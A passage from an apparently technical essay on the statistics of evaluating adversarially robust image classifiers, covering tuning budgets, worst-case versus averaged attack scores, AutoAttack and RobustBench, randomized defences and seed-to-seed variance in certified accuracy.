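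Suppose a random setting gives a robust accuracy of 46% with probability 0.5, 49% with probability 0.3, 50% with probability 0.15 and 51% with probability 0.05. With two trials, the best score is 46% with probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$, at most 49% with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and at most 50% with probability $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. The probabilities that the best score is 46%, 49%, 50% or 51% are therefore about 0.25, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.10, and the expected best score is 48.7%. With 20 trials, the chance of finding a 51% setting is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and the expected best score is 50.6%.

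| Number of trials | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best robust accuracy (%) | 47.8 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |

An author who gives the new method 20 trials and the baseline only two will on average report a lead of 1.9 points, even if the two methods are identical. The new method will also win 91% of such comparisons, because 20 of the 22 trials belong to it and, if there are no exact ties, each trial is equally likely to be the best.

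The table also suggests that giving every method enough tuning trials matters more than giving each exactly the same number. Results from 20 and 50 trials differ by only 0.3 points here, probably because both searches found a good setting.

Whether averaging over five new training runs removes the gap depends on why the trials' scores differ. If the trials differ only in their random seeds, the winning setting's score falls back to the common average on retraining. If some settings really are better, the advantage will persist across all five runs, with a small error bar. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) distinguishes the same two cases by how well validation scores predict test scores. In its experiments, the two scores were strongly correlated when the trials covered different hyperparameters. In that case, the number of trials affects the final test score, so results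 from teams that ran different numbers of trials are not directly comparable.

Real searches show the same dependence on budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for a simple logistic regression and a neural network that rated film reviews. The logistic regression had higher expected validation accuracy for budgets under about 10 trials, and the network had higher accuracy for larger budgets. They also tuned four published models for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the published scores took from 2 trials for the simplest baseline to 20 for the model the original paper proposed, and a large budget improved all four models substantially beyond those scores.

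Readers can seldom correct for this because they don't know the tuning budgets. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

The curve requires no further training, since one search of $B$ random trials is enough to estimate $F$. But the estimated curve is somewhat too low when $n$ is close to $B$. If the only two trials scored 50% and 51%, the best of two was 51%, but the formula with the estimated $F$ gives 50.75% because it allows for drawing the 50% trial twice. The error is small when a search has 50 trials and the paper reports the curve's value at $n = 10$. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines this estimator in detail.

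### Search ranges can decide the ranking

An equal number of trials guarantees little if the ranges favour one method. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, give the best demonstration. They start from the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. SGD with momentum adds a share of the previous update to each new one, and setting that share to zero turns it into plain SGD. Adam contains momentum in a less obvious way. Its update is

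$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation.) The usual value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, just enough to prevent division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is huge instead, $\sqrt{v}$ no longer matters and the update is close to $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$, which is momentum with a learning rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$. So a sufficiently thorough search over $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ should never leave Adam behind momentum.

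Earlier comparisons, however, had found higher test error with Adam. Choi and colleagues repeated one of them on CIFAR-10 with the original search, which tuned only the initial learning rate, and Adam again had the higher test error. When they also tuned the momentum hyperparameter and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. They also revisited results from *DeepOBS*, which had tuned only each method's learning rate. On CIFAR-100, Adam did worse than momentum under that protocol but better once they tuned all its hyperparameters. In their view, the search space "may be the single most important factor" behind the published rankings.

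Choi and colleagues reject searching the same ranges for every method, because hyperparameters with the same name can do different jobs and even have different units. The best values of $\epsilon$ covered ten orders of magnitude across four of their tasks. They gave each optimizer its own ranges, based on preliminary experiments, and concede that they cannot easily quantify the effort this took.

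Sivaprasad and colleagues consider that unmeasured effort the flaw in the approach, because someone who picks good ranges for each method on each dataset has already done part of the search. They propose defining an optimizer as its update rule plus a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters, with the same distribution used on every task. They built such distributions by searching very wide ranges on all tasks and keeping the settings that came within 20% of the best result. In their benchmark of nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely winner at every tuning budget. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters should in principle never be worse, but it remained 2 to 3% behind on average even with large budgets.

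The two studies disagree less than it seems. Choi and colleagues estimate what a method can achieve when a careful expert tunes it, while Sivaprasad and colleagues estimate what a user gets from an automatic search without knowing the task. A claim to the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is closer to what Choi and colleagues estimate, because researchers have years of experience with the settings for that dataset. Someone who wants to train a robust model on a new set of medical images would learn more from an experiment like Sivaprasad and colleagues'.

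Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, draw a more general lesson from the same CIFAR-10 example. They trained the network with two different search grids for Adam and reached opposite conclusions about whether SGD beats it. The confidence intervals did not reveal the problem because they measure variation within a search, with its grid held fixed. They call this hyperparameter deception, although it can happen without any dishonesty.

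Their defence is against an imagined demon with limited computing time, who may choose any search settings and delete any results before showing the rest. A sceptical reader should accept "A beats B" only if the demon could not have produced equally good evidence for the opposite. For random search, a workable version is to split a long list of trials into groups and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. They proved that this protects against the demon, provided the allowed search distributions can differ only by a limited amount. The number of groups needed grows only with the square root of the demon's computing time.

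In practice they used a looser rule. They ran 200 random trials for each of three optimizers, drew small samples from them 10,000 times and recorded the majority verdict each time. SGD failed to beat Adam in 78.8% of the rounds, which is enough for a conclusion if the reader requires 75% agreement but not 80%. The method guarantees that conclusions are consistent but not that they are true, and it still depends on a sensible choice of search ranges. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the argument, therefore advises researchers to say explicitly how they chose the ranges. Publishing code and seeds doesn't explain that choice, and a search can be perfectly reproducible and still misleading.

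### What an equal budget should count

Methods with more hyperparameters need more trials to search equally well. Suppose that a third of each hyperparameter's range gives good results and that a method works only when all its hyperparameters are in the good third. With one hyperparameter, 20 random trials are almost certain to find a good setting. With three, only one setting in 27 is good, and the chance falls to 53%. Giving every method the same number of trials therefore puts complicated methods at a disadvantage, and whether that is unfair is a matter of opinion. Sivaprasad and colleagues would call the extra tuning a real burden on the user, while someone interested in the best possible robustness would want the complicated method to have more trials.

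Wide ranges have a similar effect. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), two forms of momentum needed wide ranges because their best settings varied so much between tasks. Those ranges also included many bad settings, so random sampling found good ones less often. NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, was the fastest optimizer in the same benchmark's comparison when the search included the rate at which it averages gradients, but it only matched AdamW when that rate stayed at its default.

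Trials also take different amounts of time. In the film-review experiment, training the neural network took 39 seconds and the logistic regression 1.6, so allowing 50 trials each gave the neural network far more training time. Dodge and colleagues say that equal numbers of trials do not imply a fair comparison, and that there may be no simple way to make one. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that the ranking of its methods depends on whether the budget counts weight updates, evaluations of candidate solutions or elapsed time.

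For adversarial training, the unit used to measure tuning effort could matter a good deal. An update with a ten-step attack takes the equivalent of about 23 forward passes, and one with a single-step attack takes about 5. If both methods train for the same number of epochs, 20 trials of the ten-step method would take as much computation as about 92 trials of the single-step method.

Sivaprasad and colleagues note that fixing the number of epochs biases a comparison, since some methods improve quickly and level off while others start slowly and end higher. Searching over the number of epochs would have taken too much computation, so they ended each run when its validation loss stopped improving.

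Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt at equal tuning in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*. Earlier papers on diffusion models for text had reused AdamW and its hyperparameters without comparing them with alternatives. Bolatov and colleagues gave each of seven optimizers 100 trials on two tasks and 50 on two others, at a fifth of the full training length. They then ran each optimizer's best settings at full length with three seeds. AdamW clearly lost on two of the four tasks. On one of these, modeling news text, the best alternative had a perplexity of 61.6, compared with 68.2 for AdamW (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text).

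The project took about 1,400 GPU-hours. When the best value was at the edge of its range, the true optimum might have been outside, so the authors widened the range and searched again. Even so, ten of the selected values are still at an edge, and the paper lists them.

Shortened trials make such studies feasible, but they are risky for adversarial training, where robustness can peak early and then decline. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Ghiasi and colleagues, the best weight decay for ordinary adversarial training was 0.00281 with 100 epochs and 0.00028 with 300, so tuning on the shorter runs would have given a value ten times too large for the longer ones. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers can change several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

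Careful benchmarks can also produce conflicting rankings. An independent 2025 comparison of language-model optimizers ranked MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. The other group did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens (word fragments), which favour methods that smooth out noisy gradients, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million. Both groups tuned carefully, but each did so within a setting largely determined by its hardware.

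Finally, the search must not use the test images. Suppose 20 models are equally robust and pairs of them disagree about as often as in the earlier example, where a lead had a standard error of 0.32 points. The highest-scoring of the 20 will then look about 0.4 points better on the test set than it is, and the higher-scoring of two about 0.1 points better. So even a comparison that looks equal is slightly biased toward the side that had more attempts. Choosing on separate validation images removes this bias, but not the real advantage of having searched more settings.

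### A search with disclosed budgets

Ghiasi and colleagues provide an unusually good example of disclosure in work on adversarial robustness. Ordinary weight decay has a constant strength. Their adaptive version recalculates the strength $\lambda_t$ at every update,

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert \nabla w_t\rVert}{\lVert w_t\rVert}$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights and $\nabla w_t$ for the gradient of the classification loss. This keeps the pull towards zero in a constant proportion to the push from the training data. Both versions have one hyperparameter to tune, the constant strength in one case and $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ in the other.

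Tuning covered 17 values for the ordinary version and 9 for the adaptive one, with 10% of the training images set aside for validation. Against AutoAttack, the adaptive version scored 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.19% and 22.53% for the ordinary version. Since the baseline had more trials, extra search effort in the final comparison can't explain the lead. Dodge and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion.

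The two searches differ more in range than in number of values. The 17 baseline values run from 0.00005 to 0.005, a factor of 100, in steps of about 33%. The 9 values for the new method run from 0.02 to 0.04, a factor of two, in steps of about 9%. The authors presumably knew from earlier experiments that good values were in that region, and the count of nine excludes those experiments. The stated ranges also can't be complete for the other datasets, because some of the best values the paper reports are outside them, such as 0.067 for the adaptive version on a set of flower images.

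Both searches fixed the training length at 200 epochs, and this choice matters more than the number of trials. A separate experiment varied the length, with the ordinary version retuned each time and the adaptive one left at a single value, which again favours the baseline. The robust accuracies against AutoAttack were as follows.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
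|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 23.4 | 26.7 |
| 200 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 26.4 |

The adaptive version scores higher in every row, so the improvement is probably real. But the ordinary version does best with the shortest training and worst at 200 epochs. When each version is trained for its best length in the table, the lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.3 to 3.2 on CIFAR-10. It might shrink further with fewer than 50 epochs, the shortest length tested, because the ordinary version was still improving as training got shorter. These figures are only a rough guide, since they use the lengths with the best test accuracy. Still, most of the reported 20% relative gain on CIFAR-100 seems to depend on training both versions for 200 epochs, and trying more values of weight decay at that length would not have revealed this.

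## The case for reporting the worst case instead of the average

Learning rates and epochs are training settings, but the attack that produces the final score also has settings and random elements. Security researchers object to averaging over those because an attacker needs only one success. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. An attacker would search for that failure deliberately, whereas a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding it.

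### Three ways to combine the same results

Let $c(x,a)$ be 1 if a network classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Restarts of PGD from different random points count as different attacks. For $n$ images and $m$ attacks, there are three obvious summaries, and they always come in this order:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c(x,a)\;\le\;\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(x,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(x,a)$$

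The left-hand value takes the worst result for each image before averaging over images. The middle value is the score under the single most damaging attack, and the right-hand value averages over both attacks and images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend the left-hand value, as do Carlini and colleagues. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-image procedure attack bundling.

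In this example, a network faces three restarts on each of five images, and a 1 means that it still classified the image correctly.

| Image | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The mean accuracy over the three restarts is 60% with a standard deviation of zero, so the worst single restart also gives 60%. But an attacker who keeps the best of the three attempts on each image fools the network on four images out of five, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 20%. Reporting 60% ± 0 would accurately describe how repeatable the attack is but overstate robustness by at least 40 percentage points.

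Goodfellow shows that the gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be nearly 100 percentage points. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under each attack but 0% when every image is scored against the attack that fools it.

Real results are usually less extreme. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case. Averaging over attacks of unequal strength does more damage, and a published benchmark called DEEPSEC did exactly that. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that it scored each defence by its average over attacks instead of by the most effective one. (He also objected that it did not report variance.)

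Such averaging can reverse a ranking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same four attacks on many published CIFAR-10 networks, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and one from bilateral adversarial training, a later and faster variant.

| Network | Accuracy under each attack (%) | Average over attacks (%) | Per-image worst case (%) |
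|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75, 44.28, 44.75, 53.10 | 46.7 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62, 29.73, 29.10, 66.77 | 48.8 | 26.93 |

The average puts the second network two points ahead, although an attacker could fool it on far more images.

The per-image worst case assumes that the attacker can try everything and see what works. Goodfellow concedes that real attackers may have too little time for this, or may lose their account if they experiment on a live service. Attackers with their own copy of the model can experiment in private, so the assumption fits the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the network. The assumption may be too pessimistic for weaker attackers.

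The measure still averages over images, so it can hide the fragile points that Jung and Szyller look for. They rate a failure as more severe if a smaller perturbation causes it.

### Published scores that collapsed

Most of the evidence for this view comes from defences whose published accuracy fell under a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

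One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its published robust accuracy, when combined with adversarial training, was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with a better one. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Since an independent group could reproduce the original figure, five training runs would probably have given about 80% each, and their average would have had a small error bar despite being 50 points too high.

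Researchers then began to test their defences against attacks adapted to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that nearly all papers included such tests by 2020, but they still circumvented all 13 defences they studied. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail. The nine defences from ICLR 2018 give a better estimate because they came from every paper that met the criteria.

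One of the 13 defences, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defence combines several networks. Better settings for the original attack reduced its accuracy from 48% to 10%. Repeating that attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, also repeated, reduced it to 0%.

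Better settings therefore accounted for 38 of the 48 points, and the three repetitions for only 3. Taking the minimum over many restarts does not make up for a weak attack. The original evaluation had in effect used a badly tuned attack, which makes a new defence look better than it is, much as a badly tuned baseline does.

Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can reveal a weak attack, none of which can be replaced by a standard deviation over seeds. Doubling the number of attack steps should not produce more successes. Allowing larger perturbations should produce more, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. Attacks that use gradients should also do better than attacks that ignore them.

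They also advise that later papers cite the corrected figure. If a defence was reported at 99% and someone has since reduced it to 80%, the comparison table should show 80%. This matters for any paper that copies its baselines' scores from the original publications.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the cycle as persistent and lists adversarial training as a defence that still holds up empirically, though it scales poorly and lowers clean accuracy.

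### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would have no attack settings to get wrong. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops improving quickly enough, and continues from the best point found so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 can therefore stop such an attack without changing any of the network's decisions.

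The second attack therefore runs the same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\frac{u_{\text{wrong}}-u_{\text{correct}}}{u_{(1)}-u_{(3)}}$$

Here $u_{\text{correct}}$ is the network's score for the correct class, $u_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest score for any other class, and $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

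The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one, where it was 0.03 points higher, and it was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The variety of attacks was necessary. For at least one network, the cross-entropy attack alone overstated accuracy by 89 points compared with the best of the four attacks, while the attack with the new loss never overstated it by as much as 12.

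Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Croce and Hein don't really dispute this, since they offer AutoAttack as a minimal test that researchers should run on every new defence.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Researchers submit a trained checkpoint and a public paper, and the organisers run AutoAttack on the model. The organisers can temporarily list a model without its checkpoint, marked as unverified. The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones, which gives the per-image worst case without wasted computation.

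RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack is reliable against them. The software also warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. This happened with a k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. A separate column on the leaderboard gives the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation.

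To see how much AutoAttack's own randomness matters, Croce and colleagues repeated it with four seeds on each of four networks.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Hours per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.82 | 0.016 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 78.80 | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 28.84 | 0.018 | 6.6 |
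| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 25.31 | 0.010 | 1.6 |

The $\ell_2$ limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest single change. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. A standard deviation of 0.018 percentage points is about two images out of 10,000, so a second AutoAttack run on the same network adds almost no information. The figure doesn't include variation between training runs, which was more than ten times as large in Gowal and colleagues' ten networks.

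It also doesn't include the error from using too weak an attack. A stronger evaluation of the first network in the table found 62.76%. That is only 0.06 points lower, but more than three standard deviations from AutoAttack's mean.

### The leading entries

In April 2026, these were the top scores on the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with a limit of 8/255.

| Rank | CIFAR-10 (%) | Lead over next (points) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Lead over next (points) |
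|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71 | 0.61 | 42.66 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 73.10 | 1.51 | 42.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 71.59 | 0.52 | 41.80 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 71.07 | 0.38 | 39.18 | 0.41 |

Each score comes from one released model and has no error bar for variation between training runs. If single runs of these much larger networks also had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so several of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

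The top two entries on each leaderboard are a special case because they share trained weights, so most of the random variation from training cancels when they are compared. The runner-up is the leader's network with an added component called MeanSparse. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100. It also appeared to raise another CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack that takes MeanSparse into account reduced the three scores to 73.10%, 42.25% and 68.94%, each lower than the same network's score without MeanSparse.

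MeanSparse shows how a small error bar can mislead. It appeared to improve robustness on three networks under AutoAttack, a standard attack whose results vary by about 0.02 points, but the improvement was probably not real. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack had overstated the accuracy with MeanSparse by at least 2.18 points, over a hundred times that variation. The leaderboards did not mark any of the three AutoAttack scores as potentially unreliable.

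### Defences that are themselves random

The per-image minimum needs a correction when the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that mislabelled unmodified test images 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an image submitted 50 times has a 92% chance of being mislabelled at least once. Taking the minimum over those submissions would give the classifier a robust accuracy near zero even on unaltered images.

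The usual solution is to average over the defence's randomness first and only then look for the worst perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a \Pr_r\left[f_r(a(x)) = y\right]$$

Here $f_r$ is the classifier with random choices $r$, and $y$ is the correct label. Croce and Hein use a version of this rule for random defences, choosing for each image the attack that does best on average over five runs. For ME-Net, which randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image, they measured a robust accuracy of 18.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.82 points, compared with the published figure of 40.8%.

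Evaluators have to estimate the probability from repeated calls, and they can easily overestimate it. Suppose ten perturbations each fool the classifier on 30% of calls. If an evaluator tries each one once, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, but submitting the successful one again works only 30% of the time. Goodfellow suggests choosing the perturbation that does best over several calls. Measuring its success on fresh calls then removes the remaining bias.

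Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule for some random defences, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. A perturbation that works on 90% of calls meets this rule only 35% of the time, so the rule strongly favours the defence. The accuracy of one defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, still fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

An average is also the wrong measure if the attacker can submit the same image again. A perturbation that works on 10% of calls has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 submissions, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts on language models. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, conclude that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than a deterministic version. They advise designers to avoid randomness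 where possible, since removing it simplifies evaluation and does not weaken a defence that is truly robust.

### A trained network and a training method

Supporters of averaging can accept all of this and still want five training runs. The worst case over attacks measures how robust a given network is, and the average over training runs measures what a training method tends to produce. For $K$ networks trained from different seeds, the two combine as

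$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_k(x,a)\right]$$

where $c_k$ refers to network $k$. The expression in brackets is one network's score, and the spread of these scores gives the error bar. Carlini's complaints about DEEPSEC are consistent in the same way, since a benchmark can use the most effective attack and also report variance.

The minimum should not be taken across networks. If five networks each fail on a different tenth of the images, each has a robust accuracy of 90%, but taking the minimum for each image across all five gives 50%. No attacker could reduce a single network's accuracy to that level, because the other four networks' failures don't help against it.

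Someone who deploys one network needs only that network's worst-case score. They can train five networks and deploy the most robust, as long as they choose it using separate validation images. But a paper that recommends a training method can't present the chosen network's score as typical of the method.

RobustBench's scores support claims about individual networks, but they are weaker evidence about training methods because each entry is a single run and entries can differ in data and architecture. The leading CIFAR-10 network was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and the fourth with 50 million, and their architectures differ, so the 2.64-point gap between them can't be attributed to the training method alone.

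Combining both kinds of evidence multiplies the computation needed for evaluation as well as training. AutoAttack takes 11.8 hours to test one CIFAR-10 network on a single GPU, so testing five runs of one method takes 59 hours, and an attack adapted to the defence adds more.

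## How large run-to-run variation is beside the gains papers claim

Gowal and colleagues' ten networks, which shared one design, training recipe and dataset, had a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, five runs can confirm a gain of half a point. In other experiments, the standard deviation ranged from 0.03 to 28.9 points, depending on how the researchers trained the networks and how large a perturbation they tested.

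### Adversarially trained classifiers

Gowal and colleagues repeated their baseline ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They compared the baseline with TRADES and with MART, whose loss treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, CIFAR-10 alone | 50.80 ± 0.23 | 51.91 | 51.93 |
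| Robust, with extra data | 58.41 ± 0.25 | 59.45 | 58.25 |
| Clean, CIFAR-10 alone | 84.85 ± 1.20 | 82.74 | 80.51 |
| Clean, with extra data | 90.93 ± 0.25 | 88.36 | 90.45 |

TRADES beats the baseline in robust accuracy by 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 1.04 points with the extra data. Both gains are more than four standard deviations. MART has a similar lead over the baseline on CIFAR-10 alone but trails it by 0.16 points with the extra data, a gap that could easily be chance. The 0.02-point difference between MART and TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone is too small to rank them.

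The scores for TRADES and MART aren't averages. Because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on validation images. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two runs is on average

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma$$

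With $\sigma = 0.23$, this selection would favour the alternatives by 0.13 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because a validation set of only 1,024 images can't reliably identify the better network. If two networks disagree on 10% of the images, the difference between their validation scores has a standard error of 1.0 point, while two runs typically differ by only about 0.33 points. Selecting by validation score would then find the better network about 60% of the time, and the average advantage would be 0.04 points. Either way, TRADES keeps nearly all of its lead.

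Without extra data, clean accuracy varied five times as much as robust accuracy. Early stopping is a likely reason, since it picks the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, when clean accuracy may still be changing. TRADES's clean accuracy is 2.1 points below the baseline's, a gap of less than two standard deviations, so this table is weaker evidence that TRADES lowers clean accuracy than that it improves robustness.

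Across Cho and colleagues' five runs on unbalanced CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for accuracy under PGD and 0.27 for clean accuracy. For clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes, it was 0.68 points, much smaller than the method's 5.8-point lead there. The method's lead over adversarial weight perturbation under AutoAttack is much less secure. It scored 18.73% against 18.58%, and the paper reports no repeated runs for that attack. If AutoAttack scores vary as much as the PGD scores did, two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.15 points in nearly half of single-run comparisons.

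*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports larger variation for attacks that change only a few pixels. Four training methods had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, which the paper describes as too small to outweigh its gains. That may well be true of the gains over the plain baselines, although the paper took those scores from an earlier publication instead of repeating the runs. It is less clear for the 0.9-point difference between the two versions of its own method, which scored 63.0 ± 0.7% and 62.1 ± 0.6%. With three runs each, the difference would have to be about 1.5 points to be significant.

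### A standard deviation of 29 points

The most alarming measurement is of certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars.

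They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on the first 100 test images of each dataset. For each image, the program had five minutes to prove that no perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ limit would change the network's prediction. A stable wrong prediction also counts as a success, but this hardly matters on MNIST. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on the first 50 images and their scores on the other 50.

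| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 98.9 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 98.6 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 96.6 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 83.4 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 41.6 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 31.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
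| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 57.6 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 73.3 |

The MNIST networks had almost the same clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified accuracy differed by as much as 83 points.

Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness, published between 2019 and 2026, and noted the largest improvement each reported. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Since all eleven gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, Le and Cao conclude that published results on certified robustness are "likely unconvincing".

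The missing intervals are a real weakness in that literature. The rest of the conclusion holds only if the networks in the eleven papers vary as much as these twenty, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

The twenty networks had ordinary training, with nothing in the loss to make them robust or easy to verify. Papers on certified robustness mostly propose training methods that aim for these properties. They usually test on MNIST with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.3, many times larger than the 0.007 at which the ordinary networks were already losing their certificates.

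Le and Cao also measured certified accuracy where it falls steeply. On MNIST, it dropped from 81.6% to 22.3% as the limit rose from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Suppose that every network has a curve of the same shape, shifted a little to the left or right. Then, approximately,

$$\text{spread in certified accuracy} \approx |\text{slope}| \times \text{spread in the shift}$$

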